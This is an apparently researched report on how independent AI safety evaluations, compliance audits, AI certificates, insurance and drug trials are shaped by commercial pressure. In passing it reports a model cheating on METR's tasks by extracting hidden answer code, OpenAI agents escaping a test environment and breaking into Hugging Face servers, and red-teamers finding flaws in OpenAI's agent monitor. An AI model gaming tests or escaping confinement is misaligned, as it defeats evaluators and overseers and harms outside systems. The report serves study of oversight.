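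The testing window for Claude Opus 5.5 later that month was also ten business days. METR (2026) used five tasks to judge how far the model could speed up AI research and development (R&D), which matters because a developer could lose control of systems that improve quickly with little human involvement. METR said it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. If an investor had promised money on condition that Anthropic complied with its safety framework, even a favourable result from this evaluation would not have proved compliance.

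More testing time would not have solved every problem. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not find one. It needed harder tasks, which take longer to build than the fortnight before a launch. METR instead relied on past trends and a little information from Anthropic, and concluded that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks.

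METR had difficulty scoring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) at which the model succeeds in half its attempts. METR (2026) got about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. It did not regard any of these figures as robust. If a payment had depended on the model staying below, say, 100 hours, the choice of scoring rule would have decided whether the developer was paid.

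The version tested also varied. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) evaluated an early snapshot and recorded its observations on 23 September, 47 days before the release on 9 November. That gave Anthropic plenty of time to respond, but further training can change what a model can do. Under the rule Kalkar and colleagues propose, METR's finding would apply only to the snapshot.

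METR has had much more time when it was not working towards a launch. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They had far better access than a pre-release test allows, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

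| METR's work in 2026 | What METR received | The developer's power over the published text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The final version, and the model's raw reasoning | OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve it |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Ten business days, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off the result |
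| Claude Opus 5.5, September | Ten business days, for tests on five tasks | The same |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November | An early snapshot, a questionnaire and an interview | The same |
| Research speed at Anthropic, August to October | Over eleven weeks inside the company and about fifteen interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so |

All of this access was voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which lets the members decide when to use them. Developers can withhold access even from government testers. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, recounts a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to give the UK's AI Security Institute the model before release, although it gave access to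 similar American organisations. It was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

### Who can change or hold back the findings

Testers who want early access to a model usually have to give up some freedom to publish. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), evaluators who tested GPT-5 before its release signed confidentiality agreements and needed OpenAI's permission to publish, while those who tested the public model after release did not need approval. OpenAI therefore had the most control over the findings that could still change its launch decision.

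METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report only for confidentiality, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It also defended the arrangement, arguing that developers will share more technical detail if they are sure it will stay private.

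Sato, a METR employee, made a similar defence of the GPT-5 report in 2025. OpenAI's review had removed some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report that METR sent to the company on 1 August, six days before publishing its evaluation. Sato said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". That is a reasonable worry, and arguably a safety concern as well as a commercial one. But outsiders cannot check how METR got from the evidence to its estimate, so they must take its judgement on trust.

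A developer can also control what readers learn by choosing what to include in its public documents. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but that it added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

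The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but it didn't say how close that guess was to the threshold. Readers learned this because METR had seen the private version and was free to describe it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

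METR had been blunter in May. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and METR (2026) responded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." An evaluator can evidently criticise a developer in public even while depending on its goodwill.

This dependence does have some effect, however, and METR has been unusually frank about it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR let any company withdraw without public notice until that company had approved the use of its confidential information, so readers cannot know whether another company started and dropped out.

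METR also says that its need for good working relationships affected its judgement. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and avoided inviting safety comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Most of these choices are reasonable individually, but an evaluator whose access didn't depend on what it wrote might have made some of them differently.

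### Who pays the testers

METR does not take money from AI companies. Most of its income comes from donations, according to its account of its funding, and a small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. Its donors include The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, The Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute. METR refuses gifts from employees of the leading AI developers, or gifts made at their direction. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*.

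METR accepts free use of AI developers' models, provided as tokens, the units by which developers meter and charge for use. It spends these on its own research and engineering as well as on evaluations, so it could lose more than a single evaluation if it fell out with a developer. The conflict of interest is smaller than a fee would create, because METR can raise money elsewhere to buy access to public models, though it cannot buy access to a model before its release.

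Independence has also made hiring harder. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has said that checking developers' increasingly complex safety arguments takes people who could work for the developers instead, so METR has to compete with them on pay. An independent evaluator that cannot match those salaries may lack the expertise to find subtle mistakes.

Other testers depend on different sources of money. For o3, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes as its outside testers. Taxpayers fund the government institutes, so they do not need developers' fees, but they are exposed to changes in policy. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, is a security company that sells its services to developers. A commercial tester like this has the usual issuer-pays problem, in that it is paid by the companies whose models it tests. But it may also have the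 staff and equipment to start work at short notice, which is useful when a launch is two weeks away.

Even unpaid evaluators can become too close to a company if they work inside it for long. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators at AI companies. They would have a right to publish, though Anthropic could redact proprietary information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with employees find it hard to criticise them. But he also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents, so the conversations they need most are also likely to make them less critical.

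### What developers do with the findings

Good access is of little use if the developer ignores what the tester finds. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, looked for evidence of this. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

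They then applied criteria for significant risk, which 179 findings met. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the outside finding.

This definition is strict, so the 86% figure does not show that companies ignored 154 warnings. A company may fix a problem quietly, or announce a new safeguard without crediting the outsider who prompted it. It may withhold details of a security fix because they would help attackers. It may also have investigated a finding and concluded that the evaluator was mistaken. The true response rate could be anywhere from 14%, if companies responded privately to none of the 154 findings, to 100%, if they responded privately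 to all of them. The study cannot show where in that range the rate falls.

Its sample has gaps that could make developers look better or worse than they are. If a tester reports a flaw privately and the developer fixes it before launch, neither may publish the episode, which would make developers seem less responsive. But developers can also block or redact embarrassing findings, and the sample omits any that never became public.

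The figure measures how much an outsider can verify, which is very little for most of the serious findings. A customer or investor who reads a worrying evaluation usually has no public way to learn whether the developer fixed the problem. This weakens the developer's incentive to fix it, because a company that did the work looks much the same as one that did nothing. Governments rarely made up for this weak incentive. The researchers documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

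### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also rely on employees who are willing to talk to them. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation.

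The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October. Its addressees included OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). Korbak said he was told he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

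OpenAI gave a different account the next day. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not give more specific reasons.

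Parts of both accounts could be true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something that company policy forbids, and a company can enforce a real policy more harshly against people who cause it trouble. Outsiders have no good way to judge the accounts without seeing the messages. In ABC News's reporting, neither side connected the dismissals with a particular investment or product launch.

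The researchers also feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety. This concern does not depend on who was right. Employees who are unsure what they may share can protect themselves by telling an evaluator less, and the evaluator may never learn what it missed. A clear written rule, even a fairly restrictive one, would make this less likely.

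OpenAI continued some of its work with METR. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and another from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. The work may have started before the dismissals, but OpenAI was still cooperating with METR on a report that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's system.

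### Models that developers held back

Developers sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety. Anthropic sells its most capable model in two forms. Claude Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Claude Fable, the general version, refuses some requests about biology and cybersecurity. In its *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, Anthropic said that it had chosen a wide safety margin for cybersecurity and that its filters would still block some harmless uses. Customers who do legitimate security work may be frustrated enough to switch to a competitor.

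In the same document, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by its models acting against human intentions from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had little commercial reason to admit this, which suggests that commercial pressure does not always push published risk estimates down.

But these examples have limited bearing on testing time, because holding back a whole model while a test finishes would be more expensive. Anthropic still sold the general version of the model, so the restriction lost it only part of the market, and it may have saved money by preventing misuse that would have harmed its reputation. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that by November the company had expanded the programmes through which organisations could apply for Mythos.

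In June 2026, OpenAI told American officials about GPT-5.6 before launch, and they asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. It did so, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) said that general release would follow in the coming weeks. In the same month, the US government imposed temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both. Private evaluators such as METR can publish worrying results, but they cannot make a developer delay or restrict a release.

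### Anthropic's promise to pause

A developer can also try to bind itself in advance. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, ranked models by the safeguards they required. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Anthropic as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its safeguards.

According to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical commentary on techtrenches.dev, Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 and replaced it with safety goals that it publishes and grades itself against. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is organised around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and it sets rules for selecting outside reviewers and giving them access. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force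 since July, keeps the same structure. METR's critical reviews of May and November covered these risk reports.

If the critics are right about the pause, Anthropic moved from a rule with an automatic penalty towards disclosure. This weakens the policy because a bad result no longer stops anything by itself, but it may also lead staff to test and report more honestly. Like a payment that depends on the outcome, an automatic pause gives the developer's staff a reason to prefer a gentle test or a generous reading of the threshold. They have less reason to understate the risks in a report that triggers nothing, though publicity still gives them some.

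There is also a reasonable argument against pausing alone. If a cautious developer stops while its rivals continue, it may lose its influence over the industry without making anyone safer. Both versions of the policy include recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors", so rivals' behaviour evidently mattered to Anthropic. In his September essay, Amodei also called on the whole industry to slow down. The argument's weakness is that any developer can use it, including one whose real motive is revenue.

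Both commentaries note that Anthropic was worth only about $4 billion when it made the original promise. Its value had grown enormously by the time it revised the policy, so a pause would have cost far more. This gives the company a possible motive, but the timing is not evidence that the company acted on that motive, because its rivals' models also improved greatly over the same period.

When a company goes public, it gains shareholders who can see from the share price, the same day, how much a delay has cost them. Anthropic has some legal protection from these shareholders because it is a public benefit corporation. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026), published while the company was preparing to list, gives its public purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". Anthropic's directors can cite that purpose to defend a costly delay. Unlike OpenAI's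 directors, however, they may also consider lost revenue when they decide a safety question.

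## Security and AI certificates that customers and insurers require

Small AI companies face this pressure in everyday business, because a business customer or an insurer may refuse to deal with them until they show a certificate or an auditor's report. Customers often ask for a SOC 2 report, which covers how a company protects the data it handles. SOC 2 reports have little to do with the dangers of AI models, but they have existed long enough for accountants to see how commercial pressure affects them.

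Some companies use these reports to decide whether to start or continue doing business with a supplier, according to KPMG's *Beyond compliance*. Constantin (2026) reported in *While tech week talks AI* that the compliance company Scytale ran billboards during New York's Tech Week in June 2026 telling start-ups that a prospect had just asked for SOC 2 "and you don't have it". Scytale has a product to sell, so its campaign is weak evidence of how many deals fall through. But if a start-up has a contract worth $600,000 a year on hold (an invented figure), each month of delay costs it $50,000 in revenue.

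### How a company gets a SOC 2 report

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) oversees the standards. The company first decides what the report will cover, which can include security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity" (roughly, whether the system handles data completely and correctly). It then sets up controls, such as limits on which employees can open customer records, and collects evidence that they work. Many companies buy software that connects to their systems and gathers this evidence in one place, so staff don't have to send dozens of screenshots.

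A state-licensed certified public accountant (CPA) then tests the controls and gives an opinion on them. A Type 1 report covers only whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. The company gives the report to its customers and should get a new one every year.

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion, with the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. People often call it a certification, a word that Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the AICPA, rejects in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. Companies may ask their auditors to examine quite different things, so a customer has to read the report to learn what it covers. If customers only check that a report exists, suppliers have a reason to buy the cheapest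 one.

The company that wants the report normally chooses and pays the auditor. Credit ratings use the same issuer-pays arrangement, as did the pollution audits in Gujarat that researchers later changed in an experiment. Most vendors of compliance tools are not accounting firms and cannot sign an opinion, so some refer their customers to a network of CPA firms, which are often small and sometimes have overseas operations. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* describes vendors that promise compliance within weeks or even hours, and auditors who fear they must cut corners to compete. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said of some high-volume firms' reports that "you can compare any five" and find them identical apart from the client's logo. He works for a competitor of those firms, as do most of the critics quoted in the article.

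Referrals can make an auditor more dependent than an ordinary fee would. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists a concentration of referrals from one vendor among the possible threats to an auditor's independence. As a hypothetical example, suppose a firm charges $8,000 a report and one vendor sends it 200 customers a year. The firm may lose $8,000 if it refuses one of those customers a favourable opinion, but it would lose $1.6 million a year if the vendor stopped sending customers.

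The same article describes vendors that set the examination's price and sell it as part of a package. It also describes contracts that impose a fixed deadline on the auditor. Under the AICPA's ethics code, auditors must set their own fees, and advertising a "clean audit" or a "100% pass rate" may break the rules. An auditor who cannot meet professional standards under a vendor's terms is supposed to turn down the work.

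### Who checks the auditors

Accounting firms examine each other's work through peer review. A firm that issues SOC 2 reports must undergo the stricter of two kinds of review, which covers its whole quality control system. Secureframe, a compliance vendor, searched 24,041 peer-review records and identified 261 firms that audit for SOC 2. Customers can look up a firm's peer-review status in an AICPA database, according to Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026).

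A peer reviewer who reads only one of a firm's files can easily miss mass-produced work, because the repetition shows only when files are compared. In May 2026 the AICPA therefore told reviewers to look harder at firms that finish implausibly fast or rely heavily on vendors' software. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that a reviewer may compare about five reports signed by different partners. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures suggest that the auditor did not respond to each client's circumstances. AICPA staff also planned, from June, to contact reviewers early in any review of a firm with SOC 2 clients. Outside specialists recheck some of the reviewers' conclusions.

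Peer review gives auditors more supervision than AI evaluators currently get, but it has weaknesses. The firm under review usually hires its own reviewer, which repeats the issuer-pays problem. The reviewer examines the auditor's files, which is less direct than a backcheck because nobody measures the client's controls again. A firm that does poorly may only have to revise its procedures or let an outsider review some of its work. State accountancy boards can go further, but somebody has to report the firm to them.

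### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 a dispute over Delve, a start-up that sells software to help companies prepare for security audits, drew attention to these weaknesses. Investors had valued Delve at $300 million. An anonymous writer claiming to be a former client accused it of generating fake compliance reports and using auditors that were fronts for foreign "certification mills", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) says the writer also accused Delve of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and for ISO 27001, an international security standard. If the accusations were true, hundreds of companies might have relied on reports that did not reflect real testing.

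Delve denies the allegations. It says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the reports, that customers may use their own auditor or one from its network, and that templates are normal in the industry. In April its founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and selected screenshots. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several customers, including the software company Lovable, announced that they were moving to rival platforms. Customers have good reason to leave a supplier under suspicion even if it did nothing wrong, so their departure does not prove the allegations.

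The allegations remain unproven. In a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* web page, the AICPA says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it does not name. The notice was still posted in early December 2026 and gave no outcome.

Similar reports do not prove fraud, because many companies can honestly adopt the same wording for a password policy. Identical risk assessments or test results at different companies would be much harder to explain, and an investigator with the auditors' working papers could check for them.

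Delve's reply also points to a gap in supervision. An auditor who signs a report is responsible for it, and the AICPA can discipline its members. But the AICPA's ethics code does not bind a software company that recruits the customers, collects the evidence and recommends the auditor. KPMG warns that if an auditor loses its independence, the report loses credibility and the company that bought it suffers.

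### Certificates for AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an "AI management system", the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its use or development of AI. An outside certification body certifies organisations that meet the standard, normally for three years, with smaller checks each year. An assessor might ask whether a company has a procedure for assessing the risks of a new model, who is responsible for it and whether staff follow it. A company could follow its procedure, pass the assessment and still release a dangerous model because the procedure relied on a weak test.

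A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for certification bodies, such as competence and consistency (IEC (2025)). It bars certifiers from selling their ISO/IEC 42001 clients consulting on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management, according to the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which the Indian accreditation board NABCB uses to assess certifiers. This stops certifiers from assessing their own advice, but clients still choose and pay them, so a strict certifier can lose business.

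AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, comes closer to testing what an AI product does. Agents are systems that take actions such as issuing refunds or changing records. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance, wrote the standard, which covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and risks to society. AIUC attacks the agent with simulated requests to see whether it leaks data, misuses its tools or produces harmful material. The company seeking the certificate chooses an accredited auditor, who collects evidence about the company's safeguards and governance. The technical tests recur every quarter, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that lets certified companies display an AIUC-1 mark in its public registry.

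The voice-AI company ElevenLabs used the certificate to qualify for insurance covering what its agents do, and *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment* puts the number of simulations at more than 5,000. If an agent passed 5,000 independent tests without a failure, one could be 95% confident that its failure rate in similar situations was below about 0.06%, which still allows up to about 600 failures in a million conversations. The rate might be higher against attackers who try something the testers did not think of.

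| Document | What the assessor examines | Who does the work | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | Controls over systems and customers' data | A licensed accounting firm | Every year |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Procedures for managing AI | A certification body | Every three years, with yearly checks |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An agent's behaviour, and the company's safeguards and governance | AIUC and an accredited auditor | Technical tests every quarter |
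| Test of dangerous abilities | What a model can do when testers draw out its full abilities | The developer, METR or a government institute | Usually around a major release |

Even AIUC-1 cannot replace a test of dangerous abilities. A start-up that builds a customer-service agent on another company's model needs to know how the agent behaves with its safeguards in place. A METR evaluator wants to know what the underlying model could do with better tools or fewer safeguards, which the start-up usually lacks the access to test. If a funding contract requires only "an independent AI safety certificate", an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could therefore be enough to release the money, even if nobody had checked whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

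### Whether insurers would insist on a strict test

AIUC argues that insurance gives testers the right incentives. Fortune (2025) recounts AIUC's historical examples: Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, the laboratories insurers helped create to test electrical appliances, and the crash-test standards car insurers developed. *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, claims that a tester backed by insurance has "skin in the game". An auditor earns its fee even if it misses a problem, while an insurer may have to pay for the damage.

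This works best for common losses of moderate size. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 AI agents, and the average claim is $200,000. With a strict test, 1% of the agents cause a claim each year, which costs the insurer $2 million. With a lax test, 3% do, and it pays $6 million. The insurer would notice the extra 20 claims within a year, and could save $4 million a year by fixing the test. House fires and car crashes are also common losses of moderate size, which is partly why AIUC's examples are so favourable to its case.

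Rare losses give much weaker feedback. If the strict test left each agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster per year, and the lax test 3 in 10,000, the insurer using the lax test would still have a 41% chance of seeing no disasters in three years. During that time, it could take business from a more careful competitor by offering easier certificates and lower prices. An insurer can also respond to a dangerous product by charging more for cover, which protects the insurer but not the people the product might hurt.

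Large losses cause a different problem, because insurance policies limit how much the insurer pays. If an AI system caused $10 billion of harm and the policy paid at most $50 million, the insurer would bear 0.5% of the damage. Many agents also run on the same few models, so one flaw could lead to claims on hundreds of policies at once, and an insurer that went bankrupt would not pay them all. *'Rogue' AI raises liability and insurance questions for developers and deployers* (Prickett, 2026) reports that insurers already expect multi-million-dollar claims if people sue AI developers over what their systems do. Claims of that size would matter to an insurer, but they are small compared with the losses from the disasters that tests of dangerous abilities are meant to prevent.

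Time limits and exclusions in a policy can remove an insurer's incentive to check whether an AI model is safe. Many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so if harm comes to light five years later, another insurer may have to pay, or no insurer may. Insurers also commonly exclude losses they find hard to price or too large to bear, such as those from war and nuclear accidents. An insurer that excluded AI-assisted weapons attacks would have no financial reason to check whether a model could help with one.

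AIUC has a further conflict because it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. If it fails an agent, it may lose the customer's certification and insurance business. Its cover is connected to Lloyd's of London, a market in which groups of investors take on risks. If those investors bear most of the losses while AIUC earns fees, AIUC has less to lose from a bad certificate than its slogan suggests, although investors who lost money would probably stop backing it. How far a customer can rely on AIUC's judgement therefore depends partly on who pays the claims, up to what limit and with which exclusions.

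## Drug trials by companies that depend on the next result

AI certificates are too new for anyone to have measured how commercial pressure affects them, but economists have studied drug trials for decades. A drug company designs its own trials, pays for them and reports the results, much as an AI developer does with its safety tests. For a small company, a single result can determine whether investors provide more money. The comparison is imperfect because most of this research concerns whether drugs work rather than whether they are safe.

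### Why one trial can decide a company's future

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase I tests safety and dosage in 20 to 100 people, phase II tests for a benefit in up to several hundred patients, and phase III is meant to confirm that benefit in 300 to 3,000. The FDA relies mainly on phase III results to decide whether to approve a drug.

Da Rin, Larson and Testoni (2025), in *Firm Boundaries and Incentives*, cite an analysis of 9,704 drug projects from 2011 to 2020, of which only 8% reached approval. About 52% of the projects that entered phase I passed it, compared with 29% for phase II and 58% for phase III. Average costs were about $30 million for phase I, $70 million for phase II and $310 million for phase III, so a company's need for money jumps after phase II, the phase drugs are most likely to fail.

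Young companies rarely have enough cash to pay for all of a drug's trials. In a sample of cancer drugs in *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004), the median young company had $35 million in cash when its drug entered phase I. At the time, a phase II trial typically cost $17 million and a phase III trial $62 million. Such a company could pay for phase II, but would then have to show the result to someone with more money to fund phase III.

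That result usually depends on one or two numbers. Each trial has a primary outcome, the main measure of success, such as how long patients survive. Researchers compare this outcome between patients who took the drug and patients who took something else, and calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two treatments were equally good. By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as statistically significant. Companies are supposed to choose the primary outcome in advance, because a useless drug measured on five independent outcomes has a 23% chance of showing a significant difference on at least one of them.

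### How drug contracts use milestones

Many small companies raise money by licensing a drug to a large one, which buys the right to develop and sell it. The buyer pays most of the price only if the drug does well, through milestone payments during development and royalties on later sales. According to Hermosilla's *Reactive Outsourcing of Technological Innovations* (2018), paying this way spreads the risk, protects a buyer who knows less about the drug than the seller, and keeps the seller's scientists involved. Robinson and Stuart, in *Financial Contracting in Biotech Strategic Alliances*, examined 126 contracts for early genomics research, all of which divided the investment into stages.

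In some deals, the company makes milestone payments instead of receiving them. In a synthetic royalty deal, an investor gives a company money in return for a share of a drug's future sales, and some contracts also require the company to pay the investor fixed sums if the drug succeeds. The *Fourth Annual Synthetic Royalty and Drug Development Financing Study* (2026), by the American law firm Covington, covers 67 synthetic royalty deals of at least $25 million that public biotech companies made between 2019 and 2025. Half of the deals for drugs still in trials included these success payments, compared with 2% of deals for drugs that had finished trials or won approval.

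The investor takes most of the risk when a drug is still in trials. In 91% of deals made at that stage, the company had no absolute duty to repay the money, compared with 56% of later deals. Investors wanted more in return for that risk. Where a contract capped the investor's return, the median cap was 4.25 times the investment for a drug in trials and twice the investment in later deals.

Under this arrangement, a company still has far more to gain from a good result than a bad one, because a success gives it a drug to sell. In theory, the arrangement should slightly weaken the temptation to make its data look better, because the company owes a large sum if the trial succeeds and usually nothing if it fails. Once the investor has paid, it also prefers a favourable result, because it gets its money back only if the drug sells.

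In 41% of all the deals, the investor could demand its money back with an agreed return if the company's representations, its statements of fact in the contract, were false. If those statements cover trial data, a company that misdescribes its results risks having to repay the investor. An AI funding contract could apply the same term to statements about safety tests.

This money has become harder to get before the main results are in. Covington found no deal in 2025 for a drug that had not completed phase III. The median deal had a total commitment of $125 million but only $60 million up front, so investors often held back much of the money. The study does not report how often the later instalments depended on trial results. Instalments that did would be the closest match to one tied to a safety test.

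### What 12,621 trial results show

The best evidence on whether companies distort their results comes from ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public registry of trials. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) examines 12,621 p-values for the primary outcomes of 4,977 phase II and phase III drug trials. It looks for selective reporting and for p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until its p-value falls below 5%. Both are forms of the window dressing that economists predict when an interim result decides funding.

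They converted each p-value into a z-score with the formula

z = −Φ⁻¹(p/2),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. A p-value of 10% becomes a z-score of 1.64, 5% becomes 1.96 and 1% becomes 2.58, so a higher score means stronger evidence of a difference. The conversion makes the distribution close to a straight line around the 5% threshold, and a break there is easier to detect. They also had to remove the trials of Colgate-Palmolive, which had reported a p-value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results, apparently by mistake. Keeping these would have created a false spike at 1.96.

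If researchers often nudged borderline results over the significance threshold, z-scores would pile up just above 1.96. Earlier studies found such spikes in academic journals, but Adda and colleagues found none in the registry. This may be partly because journal editors prefer significant results, while no editor selects which results appear in a registry.

Phase III trials by companies outside the ten largest showed a jump in the frequency of results at 1.96, the threshold for statistical significance, and results remained more common further above it. Selective reporting would produce this pattern, because leaving out insignificant results lowers the whole curve below the threshold without creating a spike above it. Phase II trials showed no such jump, and the one for the ten largest companies in phase III was not statistically significant. Secondary outcomes, which matter less for approval,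 showed no meaningful jump for any group, which makes an explanation based on incentives more plausible.

The share of significant results also rose for companies, from 45.7% in phase II to 70.6% in phase III. For universities, government agencies and other non-commercial sponsors, it hardly changed (34.7% and 34.8%).

Honest companies would also produce a rise like this, because they tend to drop drugs that do badly in phase II. Suppose 45 out of 100 phase II trials are significant, and companies continue with 60% of those drugs and 20% of the others. They then take 38 drugs into phase III, 27 with significant results and 11 without. If each drug performs as it did before, 71% of the phase III results will be significant without any manipulation.

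To measure this effect, Adda and colleagues linked trials across phases. They read the protocols of phase II trials and identified the main treatment in 1,773 of them. They counted a trial as continued if the registry contained a later phase III trial of the same drug for the same condition, even one with no reported results. From these links they estimated how the chance of continuing depended on the phase II z-score, the number of patients, the use of a placebo and other factors. They then weighted each phase II result by its chance of continuing to get the phase III distribution they would expect from selection alone.

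| Companies | Rise in significant results from phase II to phase III | Part that selective continuation explains | Part left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest | 21.9 points | 18.5 points (85%) | 3.4 points |
| All others | 25.8 points | 7.4 points (29%) | 18.4 points |

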